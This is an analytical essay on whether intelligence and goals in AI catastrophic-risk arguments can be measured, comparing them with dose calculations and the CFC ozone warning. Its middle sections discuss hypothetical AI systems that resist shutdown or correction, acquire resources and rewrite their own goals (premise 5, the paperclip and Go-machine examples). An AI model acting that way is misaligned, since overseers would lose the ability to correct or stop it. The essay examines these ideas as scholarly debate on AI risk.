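# Undefined variables in AI risk arguments: can intelligence and goals be measured?

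## What measured quantities do in a hazard warning

Arguments for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) hold that AI systems more capable than people could do irreversible global damage, up to human extinction. Most versions rely on the systems' intelligence and goals. Critics, including the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, reply that nobody has defined either well enough to measure it. Warnings about physical hazards look different, since a toxicologist can state how many milligrams of a substance a person swallows in a day and another can check the figure.

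The theory of measurement, which physicists and psychologists developed in the twentieth century, partly explains what measured quantities contribute to a hazard warning. The details of actual warnings explain the rest, and they show that the numbers are less certain than they look.

### Operational definitions

An operational definition defines a quantity by the procedure used to measure it. The American physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a scientific concept means nothing more than such a procedure. His main example was length. To measure the length of a house lot, a surveyor lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats, counting as he goes. On Bridgman's view, anyone who can do this for any object knows all there is to know about what length is. Astronomers cannot lay rods to the moon, so they time a light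 signal there and back. Bridgman thought this was strictly a second concept, and that physicists may call both "length" only because the two procedures give the same number wherever both apply.

Bridgman had met this problem in his own laboratory, where he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). The existing gauges failed along the way, so he had to devise new ones to measure the pressures he reached. He concluded that concepts have no meaning yet in ranges where no one has done experiments, and that any statement about such a range is a loose extrapolation that only later experiments can justify. Most philosophers now regard his full doctrine as extreme, but the practice of defining a quantity by the procedure used to measure it has continued.

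### Constructs, proxies and validity

Psychologists use the term "construct" for a property, such as intelligence or anxiety, that no single procedure captures and that an observer has to infer from behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses hunger to show the difference between a construct and a measure of it. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger operationally as the hours since its last meal. A theorist who takes hunger to mean the body's need for food will reject that definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. For the theorist, hours since feeding is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that cannot be measured.

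Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl used an invented "test X" to explain how to establish it. Suppose scores on the test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, since it might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator then finds that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results conflict with the ambition theory and are consistent with the anxiety theory. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern of correlations, and on a theory of anxiety good enough to predict that pattern.

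People can come to trust a test more than the judgement that first gave it credibility. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl observed, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers thought him stupid, a psychologist would believe the test and look for what had misled the teachers. They compared this with the thermometer, which was first checked against the human sense of warmth and then replaced it. The comparison is a little too favourable to the IQ test, because physicists eventually had a theory of moving molecules that explained why mercury expands when heated, and no equally well-developed theory explained IQ scores.

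Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. They added that a test can also fail by agreeing too well with tests of something else. Their example was a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. The humour part correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of a general mental test, and the mental-states part at 0.47 with that test's vocabulary part, so there was little sign that the social test measured a separate ability.

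### What the numbers on a scale mean

The conclusions that numbers support depend on the type of scale they come from. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types by what their numbers represent. On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only rank order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 according to which mineral scratches which. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the property, but the zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*). A ratio scale has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the quantity. Mass, length and temperature in kelvins all have ratio scales.

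Whether a scale is only ordinal matters when scores are averaged. Suppose machine A scores 2 and 9 on two tasks and machine B scores 5 and 7. B has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. If the scale is only ordinal, squaring every score loses no information, because the order of the scores stays the same. But after squaring, A has the higher average, 42.5 against 37, so these scores can't establish which machine is better on average.

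Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales. He urged caution in averaging ordinal scores but did not want to forbid it, because in practice the results are often useful. The later *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* goes further and argues that the division itself is too blunt, given how routinely psychologists, economists and medical researchers average ordinal scores. A property's scale type also depends on how it is measured, and can change when someone invents a better procedure. The scratch test gives an ordinal scale of hardness, but the Brinell and Vickers tests put hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

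### A dose calculation

Toxicologists work with ratio scales, and their arithmetic depends on it. Take an invented solvent. A laboratory feeds it to groups of rats over a long period, at a different dose for each group, and finds that the highest dose with no significant harm, compared with untreated rats, is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Toxicologists call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level. To get from rats to people, regulators divide it by an uncertainty factor, here 100:

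reference dose = 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg/kg/day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out this method in a background paper, *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), which defines the reference dose as an estimate of the daily exposure that people, including sensitive groups, can probably sustain for a lifetime without appreciable risk. Thirty years later, the agency used nearly the same wording for a family of industrial chemicals in its *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023).

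Now suppose that a town's drinking water contains 5 milligrams of the solvent per litre, and that an adult who weighs 70 kg drinks 2 litres a day:

daily dose = (5 × 2) ÷ 70 = 0.143 mg/kg/day

hazard quotient = 0.143 ÷ 0.1 = 1.43

The hazard quotient is the exposure divided by the reference level. EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* explains that exposures at or below a quotient of 1 are unlikely to harm health. A quotient of 1.43 gives the authorities reason to examine the solvent more closely, but it is not a probability and does not predict how many people in the town will fall ill. The authorities can use the same formula to calculate that lowering the concentration in the water to 3.5 milligrams per litre would return this adult's quotient to 1.

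The factor of 100 is a convention, not a measurement. It is the product of two tens, one in case people are more sensitive than rats and one in case some people are more sensitive than others. EPA's 1993 paper says the original choice of such factors, in the 1950s, seems to have been "rather arbitrary", although a later analysis of data gave it some support. The choice of factor can change the conclusion. With a factor of 50, the reference dose for the solvent would be 0.2, the hazard quotient would be 0.71, and the town would have no apparent problem.

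Even the no-effect dose depends on choices. A small experiment can miss harm that a large one would detect, and the answer can only be one of the doses the laboratory tried. In a hypothetical example from EPA, rats receive 1, 5 or 25 mg/kg/day for 90 days, and only the highest dose does them significant harm. Because the study is short, the agency applies another factor of ten, then adjusts slightly for the large number of animals, and arrives at a reference dose of 0.006 mg/kg/day. If the laboratory had found harm at 25 but no harmless dose, the agency would have started from 25, applied yet another factor of ten, and arrived at 0.003. EPA says that the reference dose is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, and that its scientists sometimes derived different limits for the same chemical under the older version of the method.

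Still, every weak point in the calculation is visible. A manufacturer who thinks the limit is too strict can say which of the two factors of ten should be smaller and what experiment would show it. The warning still depends on judgement, but the measurements confine that judgement to a few places where opponents can dispute it.

### The chlorofluorocarbon warning

The solvent calculation starts from harm already observed in rats, but some warnings come before any harm. In June 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that two chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), CFCl₃ and CF₂Cl₂, would destroy part of the ozone layer. Both gases were commonly used as aerosol propellants and refrigerants, and nobody had yet observed such a loss of ozone.

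The argument began with a comparison between how much of two gases had been manufactured and how much was in the air. According to trade figures, world production in 1972 was about 0.3 million tonnes of CFCl₃ and 0.5 million tonnes of CF₂Cl₂. Other researchers had measured the gases in the lower atmosphere at roughly 6 and 10 parts per hundred billion, respectively. These concentrations were close to what would be expected if nearly all of the gas ever manufactured were still in the air. This comparison alone implied that CFCl₃ lasts at least ten years and CF₂Cl₂ at least thirty.

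Something must remove them eventually, and Molina and Rowland went through the candidates. The gases barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out and the oceans do not take up much. They are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere. Far higher up they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, and laboratory measurements, some of them Molina and Rowland's own, showed how strongly they absorb it. The light splits off chlorine atoms, mostly at altitudes of 25 to 35 km, where ozone (O₃) is plentiful. Two reactions follow:

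Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that enters the first reaction comes out of the second unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy many ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

From the absorption measurements and a model of how air mixes vertically, Molina and Rowland calculated atmospheric lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. At constant release rates, the concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times their 1974 level. At the 1972 production rate, the gases would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. For comparison, Molina and Rowland cited an existing estimate that the same number of nitric oxide molecules from high-flying aircraft, which destroy ozone through a similar cycle, would reduce total ozone by 6%. They also noted that chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with oxygen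 atoms six times faster than its nitrogen counterpart does.

Other scientists could test nearly every link in this chain. They could repeat the absorption measurements, time the reactions again, or sample the upper air to check whether the gases thinned out with height and almost disappeared above 50 km, as the calculation predicted. They could also check ozone levels. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) plots readings from Leningrad, Arosa in Switzerland, Huancayo in Peru and Aspendale in Australia, all in Dobson units, which measure the total amount of ozone overhead.

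Molina and Rowland acknowledged that the intensity of the relevant sunlight at 30 km was uncertain by a factor of two or three, that the rates of vertical mixing were rough, and that essentially nothing was known about chlorine reactions on the surfaces of particles. Such reactions on cloud particles turned out to drive the severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985. Molina and Rowland gave no safe level. They argued that the atmosphere can absorb only so much chlorine and that 1974 releases probably already exceeded the limit, and they called for better estimates of where the damage would begin.

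Molina and Rowland explained why waiting for visible damage would lead to more of it. The gases take years to drift upwards, so ozone loss would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, even if all production stopped that day. Governments still moved slowly. The work led to some early restrictions, but *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) dates the international convention on the ozone layer to 1985 and the protocol limiting CFC emissions to September 1987, thirteen years after the warning and two years after the reports from Antarctica.

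### Four jobs of a hazard variable

The solvent and the CFCs have little in common chemically, but the measured quantities do much the same work in both warnings. That work comes down to four jobs:

1. Someone can measure the variable before the harm occurs. The town can test its water while everyone is still well, and the production figures for CFCs existed before anyone had seen ozone loss.
2. A known relation links the variable to the harm. For the solvent this is the dose-response relation, the measured link between how much of a hazard is present and how much harm follows. For CFCs it was a chain of reactions with measured rates.
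3. The variable allows a threshold, a level at which somebody has to act. The reference dose is one. The 1974 paper argued that a threshold existed without being able to say where it lay.
4. Independent parties who measure the variable get the same reading, including parties who would prefer a different one.

A variable can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A highly reliable test will give the manufacturer and the regulator the same score, but that score may have no known connection with any harm. The type of scale also limits the third job. An ordinal scale is enough to draw a line, but a regulator who wants to set it at a hundredth of the harmless dose needs a ratio scale, because dividing a rank by a hundred is meaningless.

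### Terms for AI systems

The same four jobs can be used to test the quantities that AI researchers measure, but describing those quantities requires some technical terms. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings learned from data. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, usually over many steps. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It defines a quantity operationally, in Bridgman's sense, but whether that quantity should be called "intelligence" is a question of construct validity. The harness is the software around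 a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark if they use different harnesses.

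## Intelligence and goals in the AI risk argument, and what critics object to

Three writers supplied most of the classic argument for catastrophic risk from AI, which includes no benchmarks or scores. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compared the danger with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything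 he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

### The argument in premises

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) spell out more of the steps. Together, these versions give six premises. The disputed words are in italics.

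1. People will probably build AI systems whose *intelligence* greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains.
2. Such a system will probably pursue some *goal*.
3. More or less any level of *intelligence* can go with more or less any final *goal*, so a highly intelligent system need not have a benign one.
4. People cannot specify completely and correctly what they want, so the system's *goal* will probably differ from theirs.
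5. For a wide range of final *goals*, it helps to survive, to gather resources and to stop anyone changing the goal, so the system will resist correction.
6. A system whose *intelligence* greatly exceeds that of humans will win a conflict with them.

The conclusion is that building such a system could cost humanity control of its future, and perhaps its existence.

The italicised words are used differently in each premise. In premise 1, intelligence is something that machines and people can both have and that an observer can compare. Bostrom makes this kind of comparison when he defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". In premise 3, intelligence is skill at finding means to an end. Russell, for example, calls an entity intelligent, roughly speaking, if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given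 what it has perceived. To apply this definition to a machine, one must first decide what the machine's objectives are. In premise 6, intelligence means something closer to power. Premise 2 requires only that the system has a goal, while premise 5 requires it to pursue that goal persistently and by whatever means work.

Premise 3 is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured it as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

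Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis concerns only that kind of ability.

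The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that designers might find it hard to give a superintelligent system a goal of their choice, even if they knew how to build the intelligence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. The thesis counters the claim that a superintelligent machine must be good. But engineers never build most of the machines that could exist, so the argument still needs premise 4 to show that a bad one is likely.

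Premise 5 is the instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper by Bostrom. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only as a step towards something else. A machine whose final goal extends into the future is usually more likely to achieve it if it is still running then and still has the goal, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or rewriting it. There are exceptions here too. An agent might change its final goal to win the trust of others who can inspect it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and meets a stronger machine that wants only to preserve ecosystems. The stronger machine offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip machine adopts its goal, and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach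 if it refuses. The paperclip machine works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

Critics of this argument make four objections about intelligence: that nobody has defined it, that it is not one quantity, that nobody can separate it from goals and values, and that the argument uses the word in two senses. They often conflate these objections. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), Mitchell complained that Bostrom never precisely defined intelligence, argued that intelligence and values are deeply connected, and concluded that without a better understanding of intelligence "we cannot even define the problem". The objections need separate answers because they challenge different premises.

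### No agreed definition

Russell defines intelligence in a sentence that Mitchell quotes, so the complaint that intelligence has no definition is wrong if taken literally. But his definition is not operational, because he gives no procedure for finding out what a machine's objectives are or for adding up its successes on tasks as different as chess and diplomacy.

The problem is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer convened a working group on the idea in spring 2026. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), the term has no established definition, so it will be hard to know whether anyone has achieved AGI. Mitchell said in the same piece that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader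 than just solving tasks". They mostly avoid an overall definition and run comparative experiments instead.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about current AI methods, co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper requires a definition of AGI to be achievable, consistent and testable, and finds that none of the popular ones meets all three requirements. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The paper calls this untestable because a test would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks.

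Agreement on a definition of intelligence may be hard to reach partly because anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) class intelligence with health and well-being as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates something. OpenAI's definition, for example, favours paid work over other work. Some definitions leave out physical tasks, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Later, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warned that a shared word gives a false impression that researchers share a goal. They also argued that vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.

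This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use AGI or superintelligence as a threshold. A law that applied once AGI arrived would be hard to enforce if a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a system was AGI. Sceptical forecasts also can't be judged right or wrong without first choosing a definition. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), Mitchell expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". By February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues could cite published claims, from 2023 and 2026, that AGI had already arrived, which they attributed to confusion about the term.

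The objection does less damage to the argument itself, because a premise with vague terms can still be true. The value judgements also do not all matter equally. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" leaves open whose interest counts, but in an argument about danger, the relevant domains are those in which skill would help a machine defeat attempts to stop it. The argument still lacks a measurement that both sides would accept. In the ozone debate, both sides could measure chlorine, even though Molina and Rowland could not say how much was too much for the ozone layer.

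### One quantity or many

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, denied that "general" intelligence exists. He argued that every intelligent system is specialised and that human intelligence is specialised in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems.

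Coin flips show why the theorem holds. Suppose a program is given two flips of a coin and has to predict the third. Three flips can produce eight sequences. Each opening pair, such as heads then tails, begins two of them, one ending in heads and one in tails. Whatever the program predicts after any pair, it will be right about one sequence and wrong about the other. Every rule therefore predicts four of the eight correctly, whether it is "repeat the last flip", "reverse the last flip" or "always say heads". The same reasoning applies to longer sequences.

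Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the theorem but not the conclusion Chollet drew from it. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he pointed out that the theorem gives every possible sequence the same weight. A program that started from this assumption could never learn, so even after a thousand heads in a row it would still give tails an even chance. The real world has regularities, and a method that exploits them can do well on a huge range of problems while doing badly only on sequences that hardly ever occur.

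Yudkowsky's example was Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. It starts from the assumption that every bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives:

probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two-thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always gives heads a probability of 73% is the best possible if the coin has that bias, but Laplace's rule will nearly match it after a couple of hundred flips. If the true probability is 7%, the rule's estimate will approach that figure, while the fixed program will keep predicting 73%.

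Laplace's rule misses patterns in the order of flips. Given the repeating sequence HTTHTTHTT, it settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts each flip correctly. The person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed program. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours sequences a short computer program could generate, is more general still, though no real computer could carry it out. These differences in generality don't contradict the theorem. Generality also explains how people could visit the Moon, where evolution never prepared them to live, because the regularities they had learned on Earth still held there.

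The computer scientist Scott Aaronson more bluntly called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see Chollet use it to set limits on AI. AISafety.info, an educational site, likewise stresses that the theorem holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. They are right that it does not rule out general intelligence, but this does not show that machines will become more general than people, and Yudkowsky said that he was not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet later proposed a measure of intelligence based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

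Goldfeder and colleagues revived the theorem in a more practical form. A system that divides finite energy among endless tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will usually beat it. They also deny that humans have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, plays badly by the standard of a good chess program. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains run short of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

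The risk argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it concerns machines that outperform people at the things people rely on to stay in control, which are a small part of everything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up on AGI and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such a system would come close to satisfying premise 1, even if it were not called AGI.

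In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a better case against treating intelligence as one quantity. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any choice of how much each should count is arbitrary. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different score. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. On their view, a ridiculous mistake does not prove that a system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that humans are, and a high IQ score does not prove broad ability.

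An example shows the limits of this objection. Suppose a person scores 5 in each of three domains and a machine scores 10, 10 and 1. If the domains count equally, the machine is ahead by 7 to 5. If the third domain gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, the person is ahead by 5 to 2.8. But if the machine scores 10, 10 and 6, it is ahead whatever the weights. Bostrom's superintelligence is close to this case, because he defines it domain by domain. Häggström, who defends the risk argument, agrees that intelligence has many dimensions. He calls one agent more intelligent than another if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none.

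Premise 1 therefore does not require a single scale, as long as the machines have few important weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages. If so, premise 6 depends on whether those advantages help in a conflict. Statistical methods are needed to determine whether abilities tend to rise together, in which case a few tests could stand in for the rest.

The objection is stronger against claims that intelligence will grow exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that such claims make no sense unless intelligence can be ordered from less to more. Even an ordinal scale would not be enough, because taking the logarithm of every score keeps the order but turns an exponential curve into a straight line. Good's feedback loop is still possible, but it is better described as growth in one skill, designing AI systems.

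### Intelligence without values

Russell imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and does so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell's main objection, in her 2019 article, was that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest of it. She argued that if people ever built a generally intelligent machine, its objectives would develop as it lived among them. She thinks general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgement, so these would restrain the machine, though she acknowledged that she couldn't prove it.

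By 2022 she was firmer, writing in Quanta Magazine that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a superintelligent machine that has no goals until people insert them. In a 2024 *El País* interview, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as not killing people.

Mitchell and Russell debated the question on the Munk Debates podcast. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean even when their instructions are incomplete. She said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out one simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, and that nobody should call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue helpful or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write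 down what people mean by "good" as a single objective.

Part of this disagreement is only about the word "intelligence". Russell uses it to mean the ability to steer events towards a goal, whatever the goal is, while Mitchell uses it to mean something that includes good sense. If everyone adopted her usage, Russell could call his machine "highly competent" instead, as he sometimes does, and it would be just as dangerous.

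Mitchell also makes the factual claim that broad competence will not develop without humane values. If this is true, few of the dangerous combinations that the orthogonality thesis allows will occur in practice. However, her evidence comes from humans, and Bostrom had already argued that human minds form a small, tight cluster among possible minds. Understanding a wish is also different from sharing it. A daughter may know exactly what career her parents want for her and choose another. Similarly, a machine that deals with people will need to understand what they want in order to predict them, but it need not want the same things.

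Mitchell's claim that goals will be hard to insert could make matters worse. If designers cannot choose a machine's goals, they cannot choose good ones, and the outcome depends on the machine's upbringing. Grace gives a better reason for optimism. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because a future designed by a machine that lacked just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, might be worthless. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Programs that learn from many photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, and an AI that learned values from many examples might also make only small errors. This reply challenges premise 4, which then depends on how far a learned goal would be from what people want and how far is too far. Grace says that nobody knows the answer to the second question.

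### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of their short version of the argument, but object that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, a human-like range of abilities but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They say explicitly that they are not just complaining about undefined terms.

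Müller and Cannon then ask whether one meaning of "intelligence" could serve for both premises. A chess program that considers only chess moves threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things beyond the board, such as its power supply or the people who might switch it off. But if it can do that, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should not also consider whether winning at chess matters. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect such a system to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

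Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. The Go machine can consider the idea that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. Intelligence includes the ability to reject what is false, which is why a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that values only victories at Go, "bad" means "leading to fewer victories", and killing all humans is not bad in that sense if the number of victories stays the same. The machine can also consider adopting a better goal, but it will judge what is better by its present goal, and by that standard a change is usually worse.

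This repairs the logic, because "general" describes how many domains an ability covers and "instrumental" describes what it is for, so one ability can be both. But it also makes premise 3 a bolder claim, which now covers machines that can reason about ethics at least as well as people can and holds that this reasoning may leave their goals unchanged. If there are objective moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, the claim could be false. Häggström leaves that possibility open. Bostrom answered in 2012 that a machine might plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths. That would be an odd gap in something that surpasses humans in virtually every domain, but his definition permits a few gaps.

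Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that the AI causing this damage would be a general superintelligence.

### Several senses of "goal"

Grace makes a similar objection about goals, and it is harder to answer. Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour. People give three main reasons to expect it in advanced AI (premise 2): customers will pay for systems that get things done, training may produce goal-directed systems by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Premise 5 requires something much stronger, a system that will take almost any effective opportunity to advance its goal.

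A system that always chose the action with the highest expected utility would behave like this. But no physical system can carry out all the calculations this requires, so every real agent falls short. Grace imagines a range of such agents, starting with an ordinary thermostat, followed by one that also controls the windows. Far along the range is a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along this range but are already enough like utility maximisers to be alarming.

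Useful machines could stay near the beginning of the range. A robot might reliably keep a house tidy with an enormous set of "if X, then Y" reflexes and never look for a new way to do it. A system that makes plans for Walmart could study competitors and forecast sales without trying to take control of its customers' brains. Buyers might prefer systems like these, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. The goal's time span matters too. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend years accumulating resources.

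The argument from consistency is also weaker than it looks, because a system can try to fix inconsistent preferences and fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this inconsistency by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such attempts fail less often than they succeed, but she does not know.

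Defenders of the risk argument can reply that it requires only a system goal-directed enough to resist correction, not a perfect maximiser. The reply is fair, but they still have to show that commercial demand and training will push systems that far. Grace treats this as an empirical question about how much goal-directedness would bring about disaster and how fast these pressures move a given system towards that level. To work out how risk rises with goal-directedness, researchers would first need a scale for measuring goal-directedness.

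## Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence

At least one definition of intelligence is exact enough to write as an equation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

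### Agent, environment and reward

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

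Rewards that go on forever could add up to infinity, so Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game meets this condition if the prize halves each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. A player who always guesses one head can then expect a total of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a player who always guesses no heads. This expected total is the agent's value in that environment, written V.

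The "wide range" consists of every such environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

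They measure simplicity by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high K. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. The agent's score, which they call universal intelligence, is therefore:

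Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means the sum over all environments.

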